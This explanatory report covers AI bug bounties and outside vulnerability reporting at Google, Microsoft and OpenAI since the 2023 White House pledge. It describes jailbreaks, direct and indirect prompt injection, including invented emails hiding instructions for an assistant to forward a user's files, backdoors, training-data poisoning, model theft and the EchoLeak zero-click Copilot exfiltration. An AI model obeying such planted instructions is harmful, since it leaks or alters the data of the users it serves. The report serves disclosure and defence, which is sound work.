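# Bug bounties and outside vulnerability reporting for AI systems since the 2023 White House pledge

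## The 2023 pledge and how bug bounties work

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report certain faults in a company's products. Software firms use bounties to learn about security holes before criminals exploit them. Some firms instead run a vulnerability disclosure program, which provides a published channel and rules for reporting faults but no payment. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic now run programs that cover their AI systems. It is still unsettled whether companies should accept and pay for reports of a model's own misbehavior, or only reports of holes in the software around the model.

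On July 21, 2023, President Biden convened seven AI developers at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. In the fourth, the companies promised programs for outside vulnerability reporting. The White House's fact sheet from that day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

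### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the exact wording. The fourth commitment is two sentences long and is listed under security, next to a promise to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft.

The companies open their fourth commitment by conceding that an AI system may still have weaknesses and vulnerabilities after robust red-teaming, which means testing by people who deliberately attack the system to find its faults. Their first commitment already covers red-teaming by staff and independent experts, so the fourth concerns whatever those testers miss.

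The companies pledged to establish "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage "the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs. Responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay.

The sentence's only example of a weakness is "unsafe behaviors", which extends the promise beyond computer security. In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security rules, such as who may read which data. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot doesn't break this kind of rule. The wider term "flaw" covers such cases. It means any condition or behavior of an AI system that violates a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. AI companies tend to label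 harmful, false or offensive output "content issues" to distinguish it from security faults.

The word "or" in that sentence gives companies two options. A company that opens a new bounty, contest or prize promises to reward reports of weaknesses, including unsafe behaviors. Adding AI products to an existing bug bounty arguably promises less, because the phrase about unsafe behaviors is attached only to the first option and the existing program may pay only for security faults. The sentence allows this reading, but it is unclear whether the drafters intended it.

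The promise also covers only some systems. The July 2023 commitments applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. Read literally, they required no bounty for the products the public was then using. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023, repeats the fourth commitment word for word but applies it to models more powerful than the most advanced one their own maker has produced so far. This is a lower bar for companies behind the leaders, which under the July text could release their best models yet and still fall outside the promise. In both versions the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

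The companies also named no reward amounts, no date by which a program had to open, and no time limit for answering a report. They did not define unsafe behavior, promise to fix what people report, or say whether and when the finder may publish. The White House fact sheet went further than the commitment, describing a reporting mechanism through which issues could be "found and fixed quickly". Four days later, the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) described the eight commitments as often broadly worded and without any enforcement mechanism, but also as the Administration's most serious step yet toward regulating AI. A company could meet the literal terms of the fourth commitment with a very small program, so any judgment of whether the companies kept it has to allow for that.

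### The life of an ordinary report

The companies borrowed the bug bounty from software security, where it is well established. A company first publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of fault it accepts reports about. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 study by the research organization Rethink Priorities, includes a description of the usual procedure from HackerOne, a firm that hosts bounty programs. The company sets its scope and budget and may put some systems off limits. A hacker who finds a bug describes it, including what it affects, how severe it is and how to reproduce it. The company's developers confirm the bug, and the company pays the hacker. Many programs add a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith and within the rules.

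A 2025 flaw in Google's account system illustrates the process, though it had nothing to do with AI. A researcher who publishes as Brutecat turned off JavaScript, the code that web pages run inside a browser, to see which Google services still worked. One was an old form for recovering forgotten usernames. Brutecat (2025) explained in *Leaking the phone number of any Google user* that anyone who entered a phone number and a name could learn whether an account with both existed. A single answer reveals almost nothing, but someone who can submit millions of queries can find the phone number behind a given name.

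Brutecat's first attempts ran into Google's limit on repeated guesses. The researcher got around it by copying a token, a short string that certifies a request as genuine, from the modern version of the form into requests to the old one. Brutecat still needed the last two digits of the victim's number and the victim's display name. Google's password-recovery page supplied the digits, and the name appeared if the attacker transferred ownership of a document to the victim in Looker Studio, a Google reporting tool. With a server rented at $0.30 an hour, Brutecat could make about 40,000 guesses a second, enough to find an American number in some 20 minutes and a Dutch one in 15 seconds.

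Brutecat sent the report to Google on April 14, 2025, and Google triaged it the next day. In triage, staff check incoming reports, rank them and pass them to those who can fix the fault. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions* for reporters, the company receives around 200 reports a week, and a report that is not urgent may wait a couple of weeks for an engineer to reproduce the fault and assess its impact. Google closes many reports without a reward, for example because the product is working as intended, the impact is so small that Google accepts the risk, or Google's own staff or an earlier reporter had already found the fault. If the engineer accepts a report, a panel usually decides on the reward within another two to three weeks, and it can still rule that the report is out of scope.

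In this case the panel awarded $1,337 on May 15, having rated the impact high but the likelihood of exploitation low. Paganini (2025), in *A flaw could allow recovery of the phone number*, reproduces the dated exchange that followed. Brutecat appealed the same day, arguing that the attack had no preconditions and that a victim could not notice it. A week later the panel raised the likelihood to medium and the reward to $5,000. So the reward depended on a judgment about the likelihood of exploitation, even though both sides understood the fault completely. For comparison, SecurityWeek reported that the same researcher had earned $20,000 for a fault that exposed the email addresses of YouTube creators.

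On May 22 Google confirmed that it had put temporary protections in place, and the two sides agreed on a publication date. Google finished withdrawing the old form on June 6. Brutecat published on June 9, eight weeks after the report.

The money thus came before the full repair, and such departures from the usual order are common. CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, gives the usual order in its manual on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the *CERT Guide to CVD*: discovery, reporting, validation, triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. CERT/CC cautions that these phases sometimes occur out of order or recur within one case.

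Companies' practices vary most on when faults can be published. BSA, a software industry body, noted in 2019 that bounty terms typically require researchers to stay silent until the company has developed, tested and released a remedy. Under those terms, a company that never fixes a fault can keep it secret indefinitely. When Google itself finds a fault in another company's product, it publishes the details after 90 days even if the company has not fixed it, or sooner if a fix appears. On request, Google also issues CVE numbers for valid faults in the products it covers. CVE is the public numbering system for known software vulnerabilities, and it lets everyone refer to a fault by the same name.

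### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The phone-number case clearly involved a fault. Google meant phone numbers to stay private, Brutecat could obtain them, and the attack stopped working once Google withdrew the form. Reports about AI models often lack one or more of these features, as a few invented, harmless examples illustrate.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a publisher might offer a chatbot about its detective novels and configure it never to name the culprit. If a reader claims to be the author checking for misprints and the chatbot then names the culprit, the reader has jailbroken it. If the same claim worked for every novel in the catalogue, it would be a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a whole set of forbidden questions.

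A prompt injection is an instruction that makes a model depart from its task. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot, which is only supposed to translate questions into French, to write a poem about cheese instead, and it does. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in material that the model reads. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarize her email, which includes a stranger's message with an instruction for any AI reading it to end with a pancake recipe, and the assistant adds one to her summary. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's instruction as the same kind of text, and it does not reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read.

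The indirect kind is closest to ordinary security work, because a stranger controls what somebody else's assistant does. The harm can be greater if the assistant is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account. The stranger could then hide a line telling the agent to forward him the whole inbox, which would break a rule about who may read which data. The reader who tricked the publisher's chatbot got only a plot, and only for himself. Getting instructions for a weapon would have been far more serious, but it still would not fit the security definition of a vulnerability.

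The fourth commitment mentions neither technique. The phrase "attempts to circumvent safeguards" appears in the second commitment, where the companies promise to share information with one another and with governments. A jailbreak comes under the fourth only if its output counts as an unsafe behavior. That reading seems natural enough, but no company committed to it. A fix is also harder to define, because the publisher can train its chatbot to distrust people who claim to be the author, and the next reader may claim to be the translator instead.

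### Proposals and contests before 2023

These difficulties were known well before the pledge. After a 2017 workshop in Oxford, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed bounties for AI-specific exploits among the questions for further research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They had in mind attacks on the machine learning of that time, such as inputs designed to make a classifier err, or tampering with training data. They asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether vendors should be encouraged to offer them, and whether governments or charities might pay where no vendor would, for instance for free software that many AI projects share. Two harder questions were what the equivalent of "patching" is for an AI system, and whether AI systems should simply be presumed vulnerable until proven secure, in which case private disclosure might be unnecessary.

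The actual proposal came two years later. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". The 59 contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google, both of which signed the pledge in 2023. Their complaint was that people outside a company had too little incentive, and no formal process, to report bias or safety problems in its AI, so that journalists and civil society groups did much of the work through the press. They listed what the organizer of a bounty would have to settle:

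- rates of pay for issues of different severity
- ways of soliciting and judging submissions
- timely disclosure of what people find
- a means of reporting problems in deployed systems
- the handling of reports and the release of fixes
- the avoidance of perverse incentives

In July 2023 the signatories left nearly all of these points to each company.

Brundage and colleagues also warned in 2020 that the analogy between software vulnerabilities and the limitations of AI systems is imperfect. Security researchers had developed norms, if not a consensus, for handling faults that the maker does not yet know about, but the AI community had nothing comparable. They therefore suggested that a company might sometimes pay for information about a fault even when no fix is ready, because accurate documentation helps users in itself and developers often do not claim that their systems are fully robust.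 They also cautioned that some properties would be hard to discover even with bounties, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance.

A shorter version of the argument appeared in *Science*, in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). They recalled that bug bounties grew out of an antagonistic relationship between software vendors and outside researchers. They saw the same antagonism between AI developers and the academics and reporters who uncovered harms, and hoped bounties could ease it in the same way. They added that the burden still falls on developers, who should put more resources into finding faults before release.

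By then Twitter had tried the idea. Its image-cropping algorithm predicted which part of a picture people would look at and cut the rest. Users complained in October 2020 that it treated people unfairly, and the company's own tests confirmed this. Twitter (2021) then published the code and opened what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition, which ran from July 30 to August 6, 2021. Tech Brew (2021) reported $7,000 in prize money. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the winning entry showed that the model favored slimmer, younger, feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures and favored English over Arabic script in memes.

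The organizers found grading hardest because the rubric had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms nobody had thought of. They assigned different points to different types of harm. They also kept the contest separate from the company's security bounty, where bias reports would be closed as "Not Applicable". Twitter traced the biases partly to the model's training data, and had already begun showing pictures uncropped in May. This was a way to take the model out of use, which is easier for a company to do with a cropping tool than with its main product. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but pointed out that the company had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm and that the five winners received an average of $1,400 each.

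OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest was closer to what the companies would soon pledge. According to Rethink Priorities, it received 1,500 entries on problematic outputs, and OpenAI awarded 20 prizes of $500 each in credits for its models. One researcher felt that OpenAI's staff learned nothing of real value from the entries, though they did get more examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design, and would in future ask each entrant for a portfolio of examples pointing to one specific issue in the system.

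## Which AI reports Google and Microsoft pay for

Microsoft and Google opened bounties for their AI products in October 2023, three months after the pledge. OpenAI's 2022 contest had paid for examples of bad output, but Microsoft and Google judge a report mainly by what an attacker could do to somebody else, such as reading their files, changing their account or acting in their name. Neither company ordinarily pays for a report that a chatbot swore, invented a court case or explained something it was trained to refuse, if only the person typing is affected. A report can earn thousands of dollars, even if the chatbot's answer looks harmless, when an attacker caused that answer and used it to steal the user's data.

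Google's panel applied the same test to Brutecat's phone-number attack. Google and Microsoft also accept reports of attacks that steal a model, so the "somebody else" can be the company itself.

### Google's criteria of October 2023

Google vice presidents Richardson and Hansen (2023) announced the company's bounty for generative AI on October 26, 2023, in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*. As the title indicates, they presented it as a way to carry out Google's commitment on AI safety. Google added AI to a bounty it already ran, which the pledge's wording allows.

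That bounty was the Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. One of Google's examples is a way to change a business's rating on Google Maps by posting many fake reviews that Google's systems miss. Abuse risks are often inherent in the feature, so Google usually keeps the feature and adds protections. That approach seems to suit language models, whose faults can rarely be fixed completely. Google excluded jailbreaks, though they might appear to fit the definition.

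Google sorted AI reports into five categories and gave examples of what it would accept and reject in each. It gave the most examples for prompt attacks, which are inputs crafted to make a model behave in ways the application's designers did not intend. Google accepts a prompt injection if the victim cannot see it and it changes the state of the victim's account or assets. It also accepts an injection into a tool whose answers are used to make decisions that directly affect users. A tool that decides whether a user's messages are fraudulent would presumably count.

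Google rejects reports of offensive, misleading or false content that users produce in their own sessions, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It points users to a separate channel for reporting these. Google accepts reports of an extracted system prompt, the text a developer uses to configure a model before the user types anything, only if the prompt contains sensitive information.

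The training-data extraction category covers models that reproduce passages they learned from. A report qualifies if the finder reconstructs training examples word for word and those examples contain sensitive, non-public information. Recovering a public web page earns no reward, even if the technique is the same.

In model manipulation, the attacker secretly changes the model itself. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a specific input sets off. Another is to tamper with the training data so that the model later gives a victim the answers the attacker prefers. For both, Google requires that the product use the model's output to change the state of a victim's account or data. A report about a corrupted model that only answers questions would not meet this condition, although most people would probably consider the corruption a serious security failure.

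Adversarial perturbation means feeding a model an input that reliably produces a highly unexpected output. For example, someone might slightly alter a malicious file so that a scanner classifies it as harmless. Google accepts reports of this kind of attack when the model serves as a security control and an attacker could benefit from the error. It rejects them when the error could not plausibly harm Google or its users, such as a model mistaking a picture of a dog for a muffin.

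The last category is model theft. Google accepts reports of attacks that extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, but rejects reports of attacks that recover them imprecisely or target a model that is not confidential.

Google also accepts AI faults outside these categories if they clearly meet its usual standard for a security or abuse issue. It rejects issues it already knows about, potential copyright problems, and harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when that answer is online. That last exclusion would not cover dangerous instructions that exist nowhere else, but the rule against jailbreaks would still apply if a user obtained them by a jailbreak in their own session.

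Under the Abuse program, Google paid between $100 and $13,337 according to a grid of impact and probability. A report rated high on both could earn the maximum, and one rated low on both earned only public credit. To judge probability, Google considers what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. Brutecat's awards before and after the appeal both fit this grid.

The first year's results were modest. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counted over 140 reports and more than $50,000 in rewards. About one in six reports led a product team to act, which Google said was similar to the rate across all its bounties. Many researchers submitted jailbreaks even though they were excluded, or asked Google to accept them. Google continued to exclude them, mainly because they typically affect only the user's own session, are hard to tell apart and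 may be unlimited in number. It planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded faults, partly to learn how to rate their impact.

By March 2025, Google had received over 150 reports and paid over $55,000, or about $370 per report (Google, 2025). It had also held a live hacking event, where invited researchers attack chosen products together. Google paid over $87,000 for the event's 35 reports on language-model products, or about $2,500 per report. This suggests that Google valued the invited specialists' reports more than those from its open program, though the comparison is rough because the first average includes many reports that earned nothing.

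### Google's separate AI program

On October 6, 2025, Google moved AI reports from the Abuse program to a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, said the company had by then paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues. They said the new program's single set of rules and reward tables would make clear which AI issues qualify.

The new rules group faults by their effect on the victim, where the 2023 criteria had grouped them by the attacker's technique. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google accepts attacks that:

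- modify a victim's account or data
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval
- steal a model's parameters
- persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment
- switch on server-side features without authorization
- cause a lasting denial of service, meaning that they make the product unusable
- help with phishing, by planting web-page code on a Google-branded site where other users will see it without a warning that it came from a user

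The amount also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier contains the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications, and a third tier covers most other AI features. Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. For an attack that steals sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in either tier. In the third tier, the maximum for either kind of attack is $10,000.

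Google pays much less for some of the other effects. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for model theft and for help with phishing. The $30,000 in that headline is the most a finder can earn, including bonuses for an exceptional report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports a top base reward of $20,000, with the same multipliers that Google applies in its other bounties.

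Google again left out content issues. SecurityWeek lists the exclusions as "prompt injections, jailbreaks, and alignment issues". Alignment issues are roughly cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions without being attacked. But Google cannot mean all prompt injections, because two of its own examples of qualifying faults are prompt injections. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another injection that summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The exclusion makes sense only for injections that just change what the model writes, especially direct ones, which usually affect only the user.

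Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explained that this function records details such as the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. SecurityWeek quotes a more basic objection from Google, that a reward program is not "the right format" for content issues. So a researcher who finds that Gemini can be persuaded to do something dangerous can report it but isn't eligible for a bounty.

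Google's spending on AI reports has risen since 2024, though its published totals are hard to reconcile. The *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that Google's first AI live hacking event, held in Tokyo in April 2025, produced over 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Adding the $55,000 that the open program paid up to March brings the total to over $455,000, more than the $430,000 Google announced in October. Google probably counted event rewards differently in the two places.

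Press accounts of the full-year figures also differ. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the new AI program and $890,000 for AI reports in total. The German technology site heise online gives $390,000 for the program and counts the $890,000 as paid in 2025 alone. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole $890,000 to the AI program. If AI rewards in 2025 did total $890,000, they made up about 5 percent of the $17.1 million Google paid in bounties that year, and the Tokyo event accounts for nearly half of the AI total.

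In 2025 Google added reward categories for faults in Chrome's AI features. Google announced in *Expanding Transparency* that it will automatically publish reports submitted from December 1, 2026 to its main bounty, the Google & Alphabet VRP, if they earn at least $10,000. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and a week after the reward. Google exempts reports from special events that may feature unreleased products, and the announcement does not mention the AI program. If Google applied the same threshold there, the public would see reports of the most serious data thefts and account takeovers, but not the many reports that earn smaller awards or much of what researchers find at live events. In October 2026 Google stopped taking product reports in its separate open-source bounty after a surge of mostly invalid automated submissions, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions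 force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

### Microsoft's severity ratings and content categories

Microsoft published a severity table for AI faults in August 2023, shortly after the pledge. In October it opened a bounty for Bing's AI features, with awards of up to $15,000. It has since revised both several times.

Microsoft now sorts AI reports into security vulnerabilities, which receive a severity rating, and content-related issues, which do not. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles outside reports, uses the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy a fault is to exploit.

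Microsoft's first security category is inference manipulation, in which an attacker changes a model's answer to a particular request without changing the model itself. This includes prompt injection and input perturbation, Microsoft's name for the adversarial inputs in Google's criteria. Microsoft rates such a fault critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything (a zero-click attack). If the user has to click at least once, the rating drops one level to important. Neither rating applies if the attacker can only influence what the model writes, and Microsoft assesses content problems separately.

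Microsoft's other category covers attacks that use a model's answers to infer secret information. The ratings depend on how confidential the information is, and a fault counts only if the attacker can be sufficiently sure of the result. Microsoft rates reconstructing a confidential record from the training data as important. It rates membership inference, which means establishing that a particular confidential record was in the training data, as moderate. Google's 2023 criteria treat the two as the same thing. Microsoft rates extracting another user's confidential input as important and stealing a highly confidential model as critical. It rates all of these attacks as low if the information was already public.

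Google and Microsoft define model theft differently. Google's 2023 criteria require an attack to extract a model's exact weights or architecture. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who builds a functionally equivalent copy of a model just by studying its responses. Such a copy could therefore be a critical vulnerability at Microsoft but out of scope under Google's older rules. Microsoft is stricter about system prompts. It does not count extracting one as a vulnerability, whatever the method, whereas Google made an exception in 2023 for prompts that contain sensitive information.

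Microsoft classifies content-related issues as either in or out of scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating. It lists eleven categories, including hate speech, self-harm, unfair treatment of a demographic group, election falsehoods, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Whether a case is in scope depends on how detailed the model's answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. In the weapons category, for example, the answer has to contain information that is not readily available to the public. Microsoft concentrates on finished services and gives less attention to experimental or internal systems.

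Microsoft is more open to these reports than Google in at least one respect, because researchers can send most of them to the same security team through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm" as the impact. The team cannot accept material that sexually exploits children, which Microsoft directs to other channels. The company says it welcomes submissions about safety and societal harm and uses them to revise its classification.

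### What Microsoft pays

A content issue that Microsoft accepts for investigation must meet separate rules to earn a bounty. The *Copilot Bounty Program*, which is named after Microsoft's AI assistant and succeeded the Bing bounty, requires a fault to have a severity of critical, important or moderate. Content issues have no severity, so they do not qualify. Microsoft also lists them among the submissions that "typically do not earn bounty awards".

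Microsoft therefore does not ordinarily pay for reports of content issues in Copilot, though the word "typically" in its rules allows for exceptions. A report outside the Copilot bounty may still qualify under the company's Standard Award Policy, and Microsoft reserves wide discretion over what to accept. But it does not promise money under the Copilot rules for a content issue, however dangerous the output. A researcher who got Copilot to produce weapons information that is not publicly available might prompt an investigation and receive public credit, while a routine web fault of moderate severity in the same product could earn $1,000.

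Microsoft raised the awards in November 2024. In February 2025 it extended the program to Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram and began paying for moderate faults, which had previously earned nothing. In September 2025 it removed model manipulation, which concerned attacks on a model's training, from the award table to match its severity classification. Awards now range from $100 to $30,000. For a complete report, the amounts for some of the main types of fault are:

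| Type of fault | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation, including prompt injection | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inferring secrets from a model's answers | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

An incomplete report earns a tenth of these sums. The highest awards are for familiar software faults in AI products, while the two types specific to AI models share the program's lowest rates with several common web faults. The headline figure of $30,000 is therefore a poor guide to what Microsoft pays for an attack on the model. If a report fits more than one type, however, Microsoft pays the highest single award for which it qualifies. If a prompt injection led to data theft, the finder could argue that it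 was also information disclosure, which would raise the maximum from $8,000 to $12,000.

Under the test of harm to others, Microsoft ordinarily pays nothing for reports of a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker, a leaked system prompt, or a model that appears to run a user's code but doesn't. The last case can mislead inexperienced testers, because a language model can produce convincing output for a program that never ran.

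Other exclusions are more about managing the program. Microsoft asks researchers to report faults in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even though its own products use those models. It may also decline to pay for a pattern of vulnerability if it is already investigating a broad fix, but it does not list these patterns. If a family of prompt injections fell under this exclusion, a researcher could report a new and damaging variant and receive nothing.

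Microsoft spends more on bounties overall than Google, but the share that goes to AI is hard to determine. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports more than $20 million for 562 researchers in the company's latest bounty year, up from $17 million for 344 the year before. A research challenge and live event on cloud and AI products together accounted for nearly 700 reports and $2.3 million in awards. Microsoft had also begun to pay for some significant faults outside its individual programs, under a policy called "In Scope By Default", which brought in over 300 additional reports and led to more than $800,000 in awards. ITPro's account of the policy mentions open-source software, third-party components and cloud services, but does not indicate that Microsoft extended it to content issues.

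### One malicious email under both sets of rules

Suppose an AI assistant reads its user's incoming email and can open her files. A stranger emails her a message with hidden instructions to send him those files, and the assistant follows them. She doesn't have to click on anything, and she doesn't see anything unusual.

This case fits awkwardly under Google's October 2023 criteria. The injection is invisible to the victim, as Google requires, but copying a file does not obviously change the state of her account or assets. The report would more naturally qualify under the general provision for AI faults that meet Google's usual security standard. Google did reward this kind of finding. Among the reports from its first live event on language models, it highlighted "Hacking Google Bard - From Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration" (exfiltration is the unauthorized removal of data). The 2025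 program lists theft of sensitive data as a separate effect, which resolves the difficulty, and one of Google's examples is almost the same attack. The base reward could reach $15,000 in a flagship product.

Microsoft would rate the fault critical because the stranger obtained another user's data without that user having to do anything. If the Copilot bounty covers the product, the finder could earn $8,000 for inference manipulation, or perhaps $12,000 for information disclosure.

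In a real case of this kind, made public in 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could get sensitive company data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an attacker could take any data in the assistant's context, the material available to it when it answers, without relying on any specific user behavior. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* adds that this could include information from the user's connected Microsoft 365 services.

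Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11, calling it the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything, because the company had fixed it on its own side.

Microsoft treated EchoLeak as an ordinary security fault and gave it a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711. The vulnerability database GCVE lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the fault was rated critical and scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said that an "AI command injection" allowed an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network.

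Nobody disputed that this was a vulnerability, because the attack broke a rule about who may read which data. The researchers argued that an email from someone without privileges should have no way to reach privileged data, even when a language model reads both. It made no difference whether the model's answer looked odd or broke a content policy.

The Copilot bounty, however, covers the consumer versions of Copilot, which researchers must test with a personal account. Its product list does not include Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that works with an organization's email and documents, so EchoLeak does not show how much the bounty would pay for such a fault. The severity classification applies to Microsoft's AI systems generally, but the amounts in the table above apply only to the consumer program.

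Small changes to the invented email example would change the rewards. If the user had to click a link before her files left, Microsoft would lower its rating to "important" and the Copilot award for inference manipulation would fall from $8,000 to $4,000. If the hidden text made the assistant delete her files instead of sending them, Microsoft's rating could stay the same, since the same rule covers stolen data and privileged actions. Google's maximum would rise to $20,000, because its 2025 program pays more for changes to a victim's data than for theft. If the user typed the instruction herself and received only her own files, neither company would pay.

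The harder case is an email that makes the assistant mislead its user. Suppose hidden text changes a summary so that a forged invoice appears genuine, and the user pays it. Google's 2023 criteria might have covered this, since they accepted injections into tools whose answers feed into decisions that directly affect users. Under Microsoft's classification, the attacker has influenced the output but has neither stolen data nor performed a privileged action, so the fault would not meet the published definition of critical or important. Microsoft could still investigate it as a content issue under information integrity, its category for deceptive output, but would ordinarily pay the finder nothing.

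## OpenAI's two public bug bounties

Microsoft asks researchers to report faults in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, which now runs two public bounties. OpenAI opened the first, for security faults, in April 2023, and from the start excluded reports that concerned only what a model wrote. In March 2026 it added the Safety Bug Bounty for certain risks that are not security vulnerabilities. The new program pays for reports of several kinds of misbehavior by agents but keeps most of the 2023 exclusion.

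### The security bounty

OpenAI (2023) announced the security bounty on April 11, 2023, three months before the White House pledge. Rewards ran from $200 for minor faults to $20,000 for exceptional ones. Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounty programs, manages the reports and payments. Fortune (2023) reported that AI developers were under growing pressure to pause work on advanced systems until better safety rules existed.

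By mid-June 2023, over 4,500 researchers had signed up and OpenAI had accepted 50 reports, paying an average of about $786 each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. The pace then slowed to about 11 rewarded vulnerabilities a month, based on the total of 409 that Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gave in March 2026. A few days later, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* put the total on Bugcrowd at 417, with an average reward of $590.95 over the previous three months.

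In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced a fivefold increase in the maximum reward, to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", and temporary bonuses for selected kinds of fault. The average reward in early 2026 was nevertheless lower than in the program's first two months. The two averages cover periods of different lengths, but they suggest that the higher maximum did little to increase the typical finder's reward.

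Under a version of its Bugcrowd rules from before that increase, OpenAI starts from Bugcrowd's standard severity ratings and may change a rating at its discretion. It promises the researcher a detailed explanation if it lowers one. Researchers must keep a fault confidential until OpenAI authorizes its release, which OpenAI aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Unlike Google's 90-day deadline for other companies, this is only a target for when OpenAI will give permission, and the rules do not cover what a researcher may do if OpenAI misses it.

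### Why OpenAI would not pay for model output

The same rules put the content of prompts and responses out of scope unless it has an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. OpenAI's examples of what it won't pay for include jailbreaks and getting the model to "say bad things", explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code.

OpenAI also excludes cases in which the model only appears to reveal secrets or run a program, a problem Microsoft's rules address too. Running code in OpenAI's Python tool doesn't count either, because the tool is supposed to run code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment. A researcher who claims to have escaped the sandbox must include the output of a command that identifies the underlying system.

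OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that addressing them often takes substantial research. TechTarget quoted the same wording in April 2023, so this was OpenAI's position when the program opened. Three months later, OpenAI signed the White House pledge, which gave "unsafe behaviors" as its only example of a weakness.

The point about fixes has some force, because a developer who trains a model to refuse one version of a request can't be sure it will refuse the next. But a report can be useful before anyone knows how to fix the fault, as Brundage and colleagues, a group that included OpenAI staff, argued in 2020.

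OpenAI asked people to report problems with the model through a separate feedback form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Its safe harbor covered people who studied model issues within the rules, and it said it might reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases". Other people who reported a model's misbehavior could expect no payment.

### What the Safety Bug Bounty accepts

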